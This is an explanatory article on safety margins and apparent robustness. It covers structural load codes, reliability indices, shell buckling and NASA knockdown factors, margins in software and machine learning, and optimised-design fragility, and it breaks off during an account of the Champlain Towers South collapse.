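# Robustness and apparent robustness in engineered and learned systems

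## What a safety margin is and how one is set

A safety margin is the amount by which a system's strength exceeds the load it has to bear. Engineers build margins into bridges, aircraft and pressure vessels because loads and materials vary and every calculation is an approximation. Software and machine-learning systems need margins too, though the idea is less settled there. A margin has no visible effect until the load is unusually high or the strength unusually low, so people can be badly wrong about its size for decades.

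Two footbridges each carry about 20 people at their busiest on a normal day, but the first would collapse under 25 people and the second under 100. Someone who watched both through ten years of ordinary traffic would have no reason to prefer either. If 60 people then crowded onto each bridge to watch a boat race, the first would collapse and the second would hold. The first bridge had shown apparent robustness, which is good behaviour under ordinary conditions or weak tests that does not continue under real stress.

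Four terms describe the difference. Demand is the load, input or stress that a system has to bear, here 20 people. Capacity is the largest demand the system can bear without failing, which is 25 people for the first bridge and 100 for the second. The margin is capacity minus demand, or 5 people for the first bridge and 80 for the second. The safety factor is capacity divided by expected demand, or 1.25 for the first bridge and 5 for the second. The same terms apply to systems that carry no physical load. The demand on a web server, for instance, is the number of requests that reach it each second.

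### How design codes set a margin

Structural engineers can rarely measure a building's capacity by loading it until it breaks, because most large structures are one-offs. They rely on calculation instead, as Bruce Ellingwood explains in the NIST retrospective *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*. The safety margin comes from a design code, a set of rules that a committee writes and building law enforces.

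Until the 1960s, codes mostly set the margin with a single number. The designer calculated the stresses under the expected loads and kept them below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material yields, or starts to deform permanently. A limit of 60% gives a safety factor of 5/3. Committees chose these numbers from experience, and Ellingwood concedes that nobody knew the resulting risk of failure. The method worked tolerably well while building technology changed slowly.

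A safety factor on stress can overstate the margin when one load offsets another. Ellingwood and three other engineers worked through such a case in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, which the US National Bureau of Standards published in 1980. A structure's own weight compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, while the design wind pulls at the same spot with 500, leaving a net pull of 100. The material can take a pull of 200, so the safety factor on stress is 2. But if the wind load rises by 20%, the wind pulls with 600 and the net pull reaches 200, the full strength of the material. The safety factor on wind load is therefore only 1.2. The report connects the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England with this effect.

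The remedy was to split the single factor into several. Under the format that the report proposed, and that the American load standard adopted in 1982, the designer multiplies each load by its own factor, multiplies the calculated strength by a factor below one, and checks that the reduced strength still covers the raised loads. For a floor beam the check is

0.9 × strength ≥ 1.2 × permanent load + 1.6 × variable load.

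The permanent load is the weight of the building. The variable load is people, furniture and stored goods, which are harder to predict and so get the larger factor. With a permanent load of 100 and a variable load of 50, the right-hand side is 120 + 80 = 200, and the beam needs a strength of 200 / 0.9, or about 222. The expected load is 150, so the safety factor is about 1.48. If the permanent load were 50 and the variable load 100, the total would still be 150, but the required strength would rise to about 244.

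For the structure in the wind, the rule multiplies the helpful weight by 0.9 and the wind load by 1.3. The net pull is then 650 − 360 = 290, well above the available 200, so the design fails the check.

The loads used in these calculations are already high estimates. For wind and snow, the American standard of the time used a value with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. But the rules do not add up every load at its peak. The 1980 combinations, for example, pair full snow with half the occupancy load, because two variable loads seldom peak together. The strength factor covers ordinary variation in materials and workmanship. Calculations overstate the strength of thin shells that buckle by much more, so designers apply a far larger reduction using the knockdown factor, which is the fraction of the calculated buckling load that they assume a real shell will carry.

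### Why a safety factor says little on its own

Suppose a type of beam has an average capacity of 150 and carries an average load of 100, giving a safety factor of 1.5. Whether that is adequate depends on how much individual beams and loads vary, and the safety factor doesn't measure that variation.

The reliability index does. It is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margin, the standard deviation being the usual measure of scatter. If capacity and demand vary independently, the index is

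β = (average capacity − average demand) / √(σ_C² + σ_D²),

where σ_C and σ_D are the standard deviations of capacity and demand. If both also follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, each value of β corresponds to one probability that demand exceeds capacity. Here are the results for the same beam with three amounts of scatter:

| Scatter in capacity and in demand | Standard deviation of the margin | Reliability index | Probability of failure |
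|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 | 5.5 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 10% | 18.0 | 2.8 | about 1 in 360 |
| 20% | 36.1 | 1.4 | about 8% |

The safety factor is 1.5 in every row. Solving the formula for the safety factor gives the value a designer needs for a chosen level of safety. An index of 3 requires a factor of 1.24 when the scatter is 5% and about 2.8 when it is 20%.

The very small probabilities are somewhat doubtful because they come from the far ends of the bell curve, where there are almost no measurements. Replacing the bell curve in the 5% case with a slightly lopsided one, the lognormal, changes the probability from about 1 in 70 million to about 1 in 200 million, yet test results from a few hundred beams would hardly distinguish the two curves.

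The index can also depend on how the engineer writes the problem down. For the same steel beam, the National Bureau of Standards report gets an index of 3.97 when it compares bending strength with bending load, and 4.28 when it compares stress with yield stress. A better procedure, which measures the shortest distance from average conditions to the boundary of failure, removes this discrepancy. It gives 5.14, partly because it also accounts for the assumed shape of the curve for steel strength. When engineers do not know the true curves, the report calls the resulting probabilities "notional", meaning that they are useful for comparing designs but do not forecast how many beams will break.

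### Target reliabilities and where they came from

Ellingwood's team based their choice of how large the index should be on existing practice rather than first principles. They calculated the index for beams, columns and other parts in steel, concrete, timber and masonry that satisfied the codes of 1979. The index averaged about 3.0 for permanent load combined with occupancy or snow, 2.5 where wind was involved and 1.75 for earthquakes. They then calculated load factors that would reproduce those levels more evenly.

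This is calibration to accepted practice, and the evidence behind it is that existing buildings had mostly stood up. The team saw that the wind and earthquake figures looked low, but left them unchanged and asked the profession to show that the simplified calculations hide extra safety, explain why less safety is acceptable there, raise the loads, or admit that ordinary floors are stronger than they need to be. STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* points out that, because of this calibration, a building from 30 or 40 years ago should not carry a very different structural risk from one designed to the current rules.

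Current codes publish their targets. The United States targets are in ASCE 7, the load standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers. Modern Steel Construction's *The Performance Basis for ASCE 7-10* (2010) lists them all, from 2.5 for minor structures to 4.5 for the most critical. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group, instead bases the targets in its *Target Reliability* on weighing the cost of extra strength against the losses from failure.

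| Target | Reliability index | Period | Approximate chance of failure per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCE 7, ordinary building, gradual failure that stays local | 3.0 | 50 years | 3 in 100,000 |
| ASCE 7, ordinary building, sudden failure that spreads widely | 4.0 | 50 years | 7 in 10 million |
| Eurocodes, the European design codes | 3.8 | 50 years | 1.4 in a million |
| JCSS, most common design situation | 4.2 | 1 year | 1 in 100,000 |

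What an index means depends on the period it covers and on what counts as failure. An index of 4.2 for one year is a weaker requirement than 3.8 for fifty years, because the chance of failure accumulates over the fifty years. (The yearly figure for the Eurocodes is a conversion that treats the years as independent.) The ASCE 7 figures in the table are for the failure of any single member, while the standard's earthquake target is a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years.

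A design can follow the rules and still miss its reliability target, as happened with snow loads. For decades American designers multiplied the 50-year snow load by 1.6, a factor that Ellingwood's team had derived from average behaviour at eight locations. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* compares Minneapolis and Baltimore, which have similar record snow loads. Minneapolis gets heavy snow nearly every winter, so its record is not far above a normal year, while Baltimore's winters are usually mild and its extremes are far above normal. The old rule gave Baltimore a ground snow load of 25 × 1.6 = 40 pounds per square foot. When engineers fitted the local records separately, they found that Baltimore needed 60 to reach a reliability index of 3.0. The factor of 1.6 depended on local snow varying about as much as it did at the eight sites.

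Even the new figure involves a long extrapolation, because an index of 3.0 corresponds to about one failure in 30,000 years and many of the weather records cover less than 50.

European designs show a similar spread. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated the index for 810 design cases. The average was 3.74 under one permitted rule for combining loads, close to the target of 3.8, and about 3.5 under two others. Individual cases under the first rule ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities over 50 years of roughly 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000. Separate factors for wind, snow and occupancy would cut the scatter by about half. According to the paper, countries using the weaker rules have not reported more failures. This offers some reassurance, but failures are so rare that the records probably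 could not reveal the difference between the rules.

None of these numbers accounts for failures caused by mistakes. JCSS states that its targets apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures from human error or ignorance.

### What happens after the first part fails

The reliability index concerns only whether demand exceeds capacity, and what happens afterward depends on the material and the layout. A ductile part keeps carrying load while it bends or stretches permanently, so an overloaded steel beam sags, and people may notice and leave. A brittle part, such as a pane of glass or an unreinforced masonry wall, breaks at or near its peak load with little warning. Two beams with the same capacity and index can fail in these different ways, so JCSS asks for higher reliability where collapse would come without warning. The ASCE 7 target for ordinary buildings likewise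 rises from 3.0 to 3.5 if failure is either sudden or likely to spread, and to 4.0 if it is both.

Layout matters because a load needs a route to the ground, called a load path. If one column fails and the neighbouring beams and columns can take over its share, the structure has an alternative load path. Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in London, had none. Its builders had stacked precast concrete panels without a frame. Each floor rested on the walls directly below, and friction alone held many of the joints. In 1968 a fairly small gas explosion on the 18th floor knocked out one outer wall panel, and the whole corner of the building collapsed. *Guidance on the design for structural robustness* (Andre, Anghileri and colleagues, 2024) attributes the collapse to the lack of an alternative load path, but notes that workers who later dismantled the block also found poor workmanship.

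Designers now test for the problem by deleting a column from a computer model and checking whether the rest of the structure can carry the load. *A Review on the Progressive Collapse of Reinforced Concrete Flat Slab–Column Structures* observes that nobody can realistically predict which abnormal load will strike a building or where, so designers run the test without considering what removed the column.

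Structural engineers call this kind of behaviour, in which damage stays local, "robustness", but they disagree on the rest of the definition. Andre and colleagues collect a dozen definitions from codes and research papers. In one, robustness is a property of the structure alone, whatever the load, while in another it is a measure that applies only to a given hazard. Many, including the one in the Eurocodes, require that damage not be disproportionate to its cause, but there is no accepted figure for how much damage is disproportionate. According to the guidance, the working assumption is that most structures designed to the Eurocodes are robust enough without further measures.

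*The Weakness of Robustness* (2021), an article in the Journal of Structural Engineering, argues that the codified rules have some basic logic but a weak foundation. According to the article, many researchers have studied how structures behave under extreme conditions, but few have asked how well the prescribed measures work or whether they are worth their cost.

There is evidence that tying the parts of a building firmly together can backfire, although this is the usual advice because it lets load move to the neighbours of a failed column. Makoond, Setiawan and colleagues (2024), in *Arresting failure propagation in buildings through collapse isolation*, built a full-size two-storey concrete building with connections of deliberately limited strength. They slowly removed two columns while part of the floor carried almost twice the load that the Eurocodes specify for accidents, and the building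 held with little permanent damage. Then they suddenly removed the corner column between the two. That corner fell and the connections around it tore, but the rest of the building stayed up.

In the team's simulations, a conventional version with full-strength connections also survived small failures, but after the large one the falling corner dragged down the whole building. The team never built the conventional version, although the simulations did match the real test. Two bridge collapses are consistent with this result. In 1992 a temporary pier of the Haengju Bridge in Seoul failed, and continuous steel tendons in the deck helped to pull down ten adjacent spans. The tendons in Australia's Tasman Bridge did not run from span to span, and when a ship hit two of its piers in 1975, only the spans next to the impact collapsed. So whether strong connections add safety seems to depend on how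 much of the structure fails first.

### What a margin costs

Extra capacity requires more material, adds expense or reduces performance, though sometimes only slightly. For a metal building in Baltimore that is sensitive to snow, STRUCTURE magazine puts the cost of designing for the higher snow load at about 1% of the total. But a code applies to every building, and in NIST's retrospective Ellingwood describes designs safer than the target as needlessly expensive. JCSS makes the target depend on the cost of meeting it. A lower target is reasonable when loads and strengths are very uncertain, because high reliability then becomes prohibitively expensive, while a higher target takes little effort to meet when they are well known.

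The trade-off is sharpest in an optimised design. Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, considers a beam fixed at one end and finds that a straight taper gives the lowest peak stress for a given mass. If the designer sets the permitted stress at that minimum, the beam passes under the assumed load and fails under anything heavier. A limit 50% above the minimum lets the beam tolerate 50% more than the assumed load. Adding material also increases tolerance. Peak stress is inversely proportional to the square of the mass, so 10% more mass allows about 21% more load at the same stress.

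This is partly true by definition, because a requirement set at the best achievable value leaves no margin, but it is still a fair warning about practice. Andre and colleagues list optimised design among the reasons new structures may lack redundancy, along with fast construction under weak quality control.

### Margin in software and machine learning

Software has no equally settled definition of margin. In *Margin in Software Systems*, the computer scientist John Regehr suggests one close to the structural definition, under which a program has a margin S if its developers can state the largest load they expect and show that the program works at 1 + S times that load. Some systems whose load can be counted meet this definition. For example, designers of safety-critical controllers leave part of the processor's time unused, and error-correcting codes allow for a certain amount of corrupted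 data.

Software usually has no safety margin against flaws and attacks. A single programming error that lets an input overrun its allotted memory may allow an attacker to take over the whole program, and there is no sensible average or standard deviation for the inputs an attacker will choose. Proving software correct does not supply a margin either. Regehr's examples are CompCert, a compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system. Both have mathematical proofs that they work as specified, but a fault in a supporting tool outside the proof could still make either fail. Margins are also hard to add because software parts that look separate often share something, such as a library or a password, so one fault can affect them all.

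In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as a photograph to a species of bird. In training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of labelled examples, so developers do not write the rules by hand. A held-out test then measures accuracy on examples that were kept out of training but usually came from the same source. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a classifier trained on summer photographs is used on winter ones. A good score on a held-out test is evidence that the model can handle familiar inputs, much as ten years of ordinary traffic is evidence that a footbridge can carry ordinary loads.

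### Sound and fragile margins

Every system has a design envelope, the range of conditions its makers designed and checked it for. A safety margin is sound if a test or proof has shown that it holds across the conditions it is claimed to cover. A fragile margin depends on a condition that nobody has checked.

This distinction does not depend on the size of the margin. The structure in the wind had a safety factor of 2 on stress, but that factor held only while the wind stayed within 20% of its design value. A stress check at the design load could not show this limit, but recalculating with a stronger wind would have shown it in a few minutes. The margin that Makoond's team measured after removing two columns is valid for those columns, removed slowly, under that floor load. Another pair of columns would need its own test, or a calculation that the first test had shown to be reliable.

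## Thin cylindrical shells that buckle far below their calculated strength

An empty drinks can will often hold a person who steps onto it carefully, but a light tap on its side will then make it collapse. The can buckles before the metal reaches its breaking stress. Buckling is a sudden change of shape under compression, and in the can the smooth wall folds into dimples that carry much less load. Engineers call such thin curved walls shells, and those of rocket tanks and grain silos can fail in the same way.

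For a perfect cylinder squeezed evenly along its axis, classical theory puts the buckling stress at

σ = 0.605 × E × t / r,

where E is the stiffness of the material, t is the thickness of the wall and r is the radius of the cylinder. (The 0.605 applies to ordinary metals. It depends slightly on Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed.) The strength of the material does not appear, so a stronger alloy of the same stiffness gives no higher buckling load.

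In *Nondestructive Prediction of the Buckling Load of Imperfect Shells* (2020), Abramian, Virot and colleagues tested small cans with a radius of 28.6 millimetres and a wall about 0.104 millimetres thick. With the usual stiffness of aluminium, the formula gives a buckling load of roughly 2,900 newtons, but the cans collapsed at between 761 and 1,108 newtons.

Aircraft designers found the same gap between calculated and actual strength in the late 1920s, when they began to use thin shells to carry load. According to NASA's design guide *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), some test cylinders buckled at 10% of the calculated load. Results varied widely, even when one researcher tested cylinders that were meant to be identical. An ordinary safety factor of 1.5 or 2 on the calculated load would not have covered such a large shortfall.

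### Why a small dent costs so much strength

A plain cylinder has nearly the same curvature, thickness and stress everywhere, and its buckles are small compared with its surface, so it has no preferred place or pattern in which to buckle. Theory predicts many patterns, with different numbers of waves around and along the cylinder, at almost the same load. *Imperfection Sensitivity* (Bushnell, 2011) contrasts this with a cylinder under outside pressure, which has larger buckles and buckling loads that are further apart. Dents weaken that cylinder much less.

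The load a cylinder can carry falls steeply once it buckles. A smooth cylinder resists shortening mainly through compression within its surface, and a thin wall is very stiff in that direction. After dimples form, the wall can shorten largely by bending, which takes far less force. In 1941 Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien showed that a buckled cylinder can be in equilibrium well below the classical load. Over a wide range of loads, then, the same cylinder can be either smooth or dimpled, and a sufficient push, such as the tap on the can, will move it from one state to the other.

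A dent has a similar effect even without a tap. As the load rises, the dent deepens and the wall around it softens, so the load peaks below the classical value and then drops. Donnell and Wan calculated load curves of this kind in 1950 and found that larger imperfections gave lower peaks. A large loss of strength caused by small departures from the ideal shape is called imperfection sensitivity.

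Some thin walls, such as a flat plate held at its edges, don't have this problem because they keep carrying load after they buckle. Bushnell shows a photograph of a glider in a tight turn with buckles in the upper skin of its wings. The skin is sensitive to dents, but the strength of the whole wing isn't, because strong spars inside it take over the load.

The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how much strength an imperfection removes, in a theory that he first set out in his doctoral thesis of 1945. For a cylinder with slight ripples that run around it like the hoops of a barrel, the relation is

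γ = 1 + αε − √(αε(2 + αε)).

Here γ is the buckling load as a fraction of the classical load, and ε is the ripple's height divided by the wall thickness. The constant α equals ¾√(3(1 − ν²)), where ν is Poisson's ratio, and is about 1.24 for ordinary metals.

If a wall 1 millimetre thick has a ripple of 0.1 millimetres, ε is 0.1 and αε is 0.124, so γ = 1.124 − √(0.124 × 2.124) = 1.124 − 0.513, or about 0.61, a 39% loss of strength. With a ripple of 0.5 millimetres, αε is 0.620 and γ = 1.620 − 1.274, or about 0.35, a loss of 65%. The first small part of the imperfection causes most of the damage, because the loss at first grows with the square root of ε. Even a ripple of 0.01 millimetres, thinner than a human hair, reduces the strength by about 15%.

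Real imperfections in shape are less regular than Koiter's ripples. They are the main cause of the gap between calculated and actual strength, but not the only one. NASA's guide puts the effect of bending near the held ends of a plain cylinder at 10% to 20%. In one study, uneven loading lowered the strength by another 3% to 5%, but by less than 1% once the researchers included the measured shape of the wall.

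Experiments on spheres under outside pressure support this explanation. In the 1960s, R. L. Carlson and colleagues made metal spheres by electroforming, which builds up a thin layer of metal with an electric current, and polished them chemically. *The most severe imperfection governs the buckling strength* (Derveni, Choquart and colleagues, 2024) recounts that as the team eliminated the severe defects, the buckling pressure rose from about 0.05 to about 0.86 of the value that classical theory predicts for a perfect sphere.

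Derveni's team repeated the exercise in computer simulations of hemispheres with many dimples. In one example with 13 dimples, the hemisphere buckled at 0.44 of the classical pressure. Removing the shallowest dimples until only the deepest remained did not change this figure, while removing the deepest ones first raised it to 0.93. But the dimples in these simulations all had the same width and lay too far apart to affect each other, which made it easy to tell which one weakened the hemisphere most.

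When dents differ in width, their depth is a poor guide to whether a cylinder will buckle. In *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, Yang and Schneider (2026) calculated how a cylinder with a single smooth dent behaves as its ends move together. At one setting, a cylinder with a dent about as deep as the wall is thick had buckled, while cylinders with shallower or deeper dents had not. At another setting, a dent of that depth caused buckling only if its width parameter was between 0.82 and 0.99 times the length of a classical buckle.

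Yang and Schneider trace this to the dimpled states of a perfect cylinder, which can sit anywhere around its circumference. A dent pins some of these states in place, and its exact shape determines which one the smooth wall runs into first. A small change in the dent can switch the cylinder from one kind of instability to another, and the buckling point may then jump. These calculations are for one idealised dent, but they show that an inspector who rejects only the deepest dents could pass a weaker shell and scrap a stronger one.

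### NASA's knockdown factor

Koiter's theory was of little direct use to designers in the 1960s, who did not know the shape of a shell they had yet to build and had no computers that could analyse it. They used test results instead, and set the knockdown factor low enough that most of the tested cylinders had carried at least that fraction of the classical load. NASA published a common rule in 1965 and revised it in 1968. For a plain cylinder under axial compression the factor is

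γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = √(r/t) / 16,

for cylinders whose radius is less than 1,500 times the wall thickness. Thinner walls get a lower factor. It is 0.58 when the radius is 100 times the thickness and 0.22 when it is 1,000 times.

For an aluminium cylinder with a radius 500 times its wall thickness, the classical stress is 0.605 × 70,000 / 500, or about 85 megapascals. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so φ is 1.40 and e^(−φ) is 0.247. The factor is then 1 − 0.901 × 0.753, or 0.32, and the usable stress is about 27 megapascals. A designer who used the classical formula with a safety factor of 2 would allow 42 megapascals, over 50% more than the tests support. In Koiter's relation, a factor of 0.32 corresponds to a ripple with a height a little over half the wall thickness.

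The rule is based on about 200 compression tests from 1928 to 1960, on cylinders of steel, aluminium and plastic film. It therefore depends on new shells being similar in kind to those specimens and at least as well made. The rule seems not to cover drinks cans. Their radius is about 275 times their wall thickness, so the formula gives a factor of 0.42 and a load of about 1,200 newtons, but none of Abramian's cans carried that much. Each can had a small drilled hole, though the team saw no sign that the holes weakened them. The comparison is rough because a can with shaped ends is not a laboratory cylinder, but a lower bound on one population of shells need not hold for another.

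### The case that the old factors waste material

The old tests probably underestimate the strength of modern rocket cylinders. Many of the specimens dated from before 1950, when researchers did not yet recognise how much the initial shape mattered and had little reason to control it strictly. According to NASA's guide, later tests in the same collection tended to give higher loads, and precisely made cylinders often reach 70% to 90% of the classical value. Most large rocket tanks also have ribs machined into the wall, which make them less sensitive to dents. For such cylinders many designers use a factor of 0.65, the lowest result in a set of older tests.

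The old guidance for cylinders made of layered materials was based on tests of only twelve specimens, three of aluminium and reinforced plastic and nine of glass fibre, so nobody could say with much confidence whether the margin was too large or too small.

In 2007 NASA started a project to replace the factors for its launch vehicles. *Test and Analysis of Buckling-Critical Stiffened Metallic Launch Vehicle Cylinders*, by Hilburger, Lindell and colleagues, describes tests of eight cylinders 8 feet (2.4 metres) across and two full-size ones 27.5 feet (8.4 metres) across. Each smaller cylinder was made of three ribbed panels of aluminium-lithium alloy, welded along their edges. The team scanned the outer surface of each cylinder, put the measured shape into a computer model, and then loaded the real cylinder with different combinations of compression, bending and internal pressure.

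The full-size tests took place in March 2011 and December 2013. For the second, engineers made the cylinder from panels left over from the space shuttle's fuel tanks and painted 70,000 dots on it so that cameras could follow its movement. It buckled under almost a million pounds of force (over 4 million newtons). At the time NASA said that new guidelines could cut the weight of launch vehicles by 20%.

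Hilburger and colleagues found good qualitative agreement between the models and the tests of the smaller cylinders, but also several discrepancies. They attributed these to differences in wall and rib dimensions, in the measured shape, and in how the models represented the ends and the loading. Refining the models improved the match significantly. Because the refinements came after the tests, the improved match is weaker evidence for the models than a correct prediction for the next cylinder would be.

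The scans showed that a manufacturing method leaves a recognisable pattern of errors. On the smaller cylinders, the wall dipped inward at each of the three welds. A large tank section made from eight panels had eight such dips, each about 0.9 inches deep, ten times the thickness of the skin between the ribs. If a factory always produces the same pattern, designers can include it in their models before they build a new tank.

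The 2020 revision of NASA's guide keeps the 1968 formula for plain cylinders and adds two other methods. One uses Koiter's theory to extend the old test results to ribbed and layered cylinders. The other replaces the single factor with detailed simulations of the actual structure. According to the guide, the models used in these simulations should predict test loads to within about 10%, and the imperfections should be either measured or the worst expected. In a worked example for a ribbed tank, three calculations, a simple one using the new factors and two more detailed ones, gave design loads within 4% of each other.

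A margin set this way uses less metal, but its reliability depends on how closely the modelled shape matches the manufactured tank. A new welding process could change the pattern of dips, and designers would then have to measure it again. The older, heavier design might have had enough spare strength to tolerate the change.

Wagner, Hühne and colleagues (2025), in *Structured chaos*, argue that designers can save weight on simpler shells too, because the scatter in historical test results was less random than it looked. They replotted the results against a measure that includes the cylinder's length as well as its radius and thickness. On this measure, the lowest strengths fell, partly recovered and fell again as the shells became more slender. In their simulations, the worst cases came from errors spread over the whole shell at low values of the measure and from local weak spots at high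 values. They report weight savings of 14% in case studies and up to 31% in optimised designs.

The team treated each series of tests separately, on the reasonable assumption that each laboratory made its shells to a fairly constant quality. When one series was weaker than the others, they attributed this to poorer manufacture, which is plausible but cannot be checked because the old records do not give the size of the imperfections.

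### Measuring one shell without breaking it

A knockdown factor describes a population of shells. To find the capacity of an individual shell, engineers have traditionally had to crush it. In *Stability Landscape of Shell Buckling*, Virot, Kreilos and colleagues (2017) instead pushed gently on the side of a loaded cylinder. Abramian's team developed this into a way to predict the buckling load.

The researchers put a can under a moderate load and press a small steel ball into its side. When the resistance peaks, they withdraw the ball, and the wall springs back undamaged. They then raise the load by about 25 newtons and repeat the push. The peak gets smaller as the load approaches the buckling load, because a weaker push can tip the wall into its dimpled state. The peaks lie along a nearly straight line when plotted against the load, and the can is predicted to buckle at the load where that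 line reaches zero. In one test the prediction was 893 newtons, and the can buckled at 887.

The method works only if the ball presses where buckling will start. Abramian's team drilled a hole 1 millimetre wide in each of 38 cans to encourage buckling to begin there. The prediction errors had a standard deviation of 6.9% over the whole set and 2.7% for the cans that did start to buckle near the hole. Predictions failed when the ball pressed more than about a centimetre from the hole. One very weak can collapsed during the first loading, before the team had probed it.

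Cuccia, Serlin and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Localized Failure Mechanism for Real Cylindrical Shells*, did not need the hole. They scanned three ordinary cans and used a simulation to find where each would begin to buckle. Probing at those places predicted the buckling loads to within 1%. It seems harder to calculate the load itself than the place where buckling begins. For another can, which the team had dented on purpose, the simulated buckling load was about 12% off.

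Three cans are a small sample, and finding the right place took very accurate scans. The calculated position is also sensitive to how the ends of the shell are held. Cuccia's team suggests watching the loaded wall for the dimple, which was already visible in aluminium cans at 60% of the buckling load.

The shell also has to carry a large part of its buckling load during the test. Judging by the straight line in Abramian's example, the last push came at around 770 newtons, or 87% of the load that destroyed the can. Engineers may not want to load a finished rocket tank that heavily, but if they stop earlier, they have to extrapolate further. Nobody in these experiments tested anything larger than a drinks can, but for the shells they did test, the method gave a measured margin for each individual shell, which a knockdown factor cannot do.

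### What optimisation does to the margin

Optimising Ben-Haim's tapered beam left it with no spare strength above the assumed load. Optimising a structure that can buckle can also make its strength less certain.

The skin of a flat panel with stiffening ribs can buckle between the ribs, or the whole panel can bow outward. If the skin buckles at a load of 100 and the panel bows at 150, a designer who wants the highest buckling load for a given weight will move metal from the ribs to the skin until both happen at, say, 120. The panel's calculated strength is now 20% higher. But a slight dent makes the skin less stiff, and the panel needs that stiffness to avoid bowing at the same load. This interaction mattered less in the original design because the bowing load was well above 100. Bushnell describes the effect in optimised panels of this kind, although a plain flat plate is not sensitive to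 imperfections. The designer has removed spare capacity by bringing the panel's buckling loads together, and those of a plain cylinder are already close together.

Layered composites show a similar trade-off. Changing only the order of the layers can double the calculated buckling load, but NASA's guide cites studies by Khot and Venkayya in which layer designs chosen for a high buckling load were also more sensitive to imperfections. The guide adds that designers can choose layers that both raise the load and lower the sensitivity. A designer has reason to look for such a design when optimising the strength of a dented shell, but not when optimising that of a perfect one.

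The physicist Jean Carlson (not the Carlson of the sphere experiments) and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a general account of this pattern in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). They argued that the design or evolution that makes complex systems robust to the stresses they usually meet also leaves them fragile to rare stresses and to design flaws. Their main example was a forest in which a manager who knows where sparks usually land places firebreaks to save as much timber as possible.

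In a simple example, a forest has an eastern and a western half of 100 hectares each, and 99% of fires start in the east. The manager can divide the forest into at most 12 plots, and a fire burns the whole plot in which it starts. Dividing the east into 11 equal plots and leaving the west as one gives the lowest average loss. The average fire then burns 0.99 × 9.1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10 hectares, compared with 16.7 if each half had six equal plots. If the weather changes and half the fires start in the west, the average loss rises to about 55 hectares in the optimised forest but stays at 16.7 in the evenly divided one.

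Carlson and Doyle also showed that optimised systems of this type produce many small losses and a few enormous ones, with sizes that follow a power law. They pointed to similar distributions in real data, including forest fires, but this is fairly weak support because many quite different processes produce power laws.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer raised a more practical objection in *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (2002). The manager in the original model minimises the average loss, even if that allows an occasional disaster. When they gave the manager an aversion to large losses, very large fires became much rarer. In the 12-plot forest, moving one plot from east to west raises the average loss only from 10.0 to 10.4 hectares, but halves the worst possible fire from 100 hectares to 50. The fragility came from minimising only the average loss, and accepting a slightly higher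 average removed much of it. But risk aversion helps only with dangers the manager has thought of. An aversion to large fires would not lead the manager to protect the trees against a disease that spreads across firebreaks.

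## Champlain Towers South, which stood for forty years with too little margin

At 1:22 a.m. on 24 June 2021, the middle and east parts of Champlain Towers South, a beachfront block of 136 flats in Surfside, Florida, collapsed, killing 98 people. There had been no storm or explosion. The building had 12 storeys and a penthouse, and had stood since 1981. On its south side, a street-level concrete deck held the swimming pool, planters and some parking, and formed the roof of the basement garage.

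The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that investigates major building failures, spent nearly five years studying the collapse. In findings presented on video in June 2026, NIST (2026) concluded that the failure most likely began in the pool deck about three weeks before the tower fell. Parts of the deck had far too little margin from the time it was built.

The team still had to write its final report, according to the NIST (2026) press release, although *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* (Golden, 2026), an Associated Press story published the next day, called the findings a final report. NIST had not published the report by early December 2026, so the full test results and calculations are not yet public. NIST warns that details may change if new evidence turns up.

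### How a column punches through a slab

The deck was mostly a flat plate, a concrete slab that sits directly on columns without beams. The weight around each column reaches it through a small ring of concrete. As the slab bends down on every side, its top surface stretches over the column and diagonal cracks open inside the slab. When a crack is too wide for its two faces to grip each other, the connection loses most of its strength. If nothing else holds the slab up, it slides down the column, which looks as if it had punched through the floor. Engineers call this a punching shear failure.

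Steel bars near the top of the slab hold the cracks closed, and their height matters. American codes estimate punching strength by multiplying a permitted stress by an area, which for a square column is

area = 4 × (c + d) × d,

where c is the width of the column and d is the height of the top steel above the underside of the slab. Lowering the steel reduces both factors that contain d.

### Where the margin went

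NIST hired a structural design firm to check the original design against the code of its day. The firm found widespread shortfalls in the pool deck and part of the parking deck, in the slab's bending strength and in its connections to the columns. In some places the design provided less than half the required strength. NIST also blames limitations in the codes, but to a lesser extent.

The builders then set the top steel deeper than the three quarters of an inch shown on the drawings. In pieces of the deck recovered from the site, it generally lay about 2 inches below the surface. For a slab 10 inches thick on a column 16 inches wide (round numbers, ignoring the thickness of the bars), this reduces d, the depth from the steel to the bottom of the slab, from 9.25 to 8 inches. The area resisting punching falls from 934 to 768 square inches, which lowers the punching strength by about 18%.

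There was also too little steel over the columns. In one example the drawings required four bars to cross a column in each direction, and the investigators found two. Near the columns, the bars were 20% to 40% further apart than drawn. No surviving records show whether the design engineer approved these changes or whether an inspector saw them.

Later the deck had to carry more weight. It held large planters that the drawings did not show, and for much of the building's life these contained palm trees. When the deck was about 15 years old, the condominium association had it repaired because of cracks, leaks and rusting steel. Workers laid a new waterproof membrane, sand and paving, and left some of the old tiles underneath. The repair was meant to protect the deck from further corrosion, but it added load to a slab that was already too weak.

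Corrosion kept reducing the deck's capacity. Some recovered reinforcing bars were almost clean and others were badly rusted, and sometimes the condition varied along a single bar. The worst corrosion tended to be under planters and where salty water got in.

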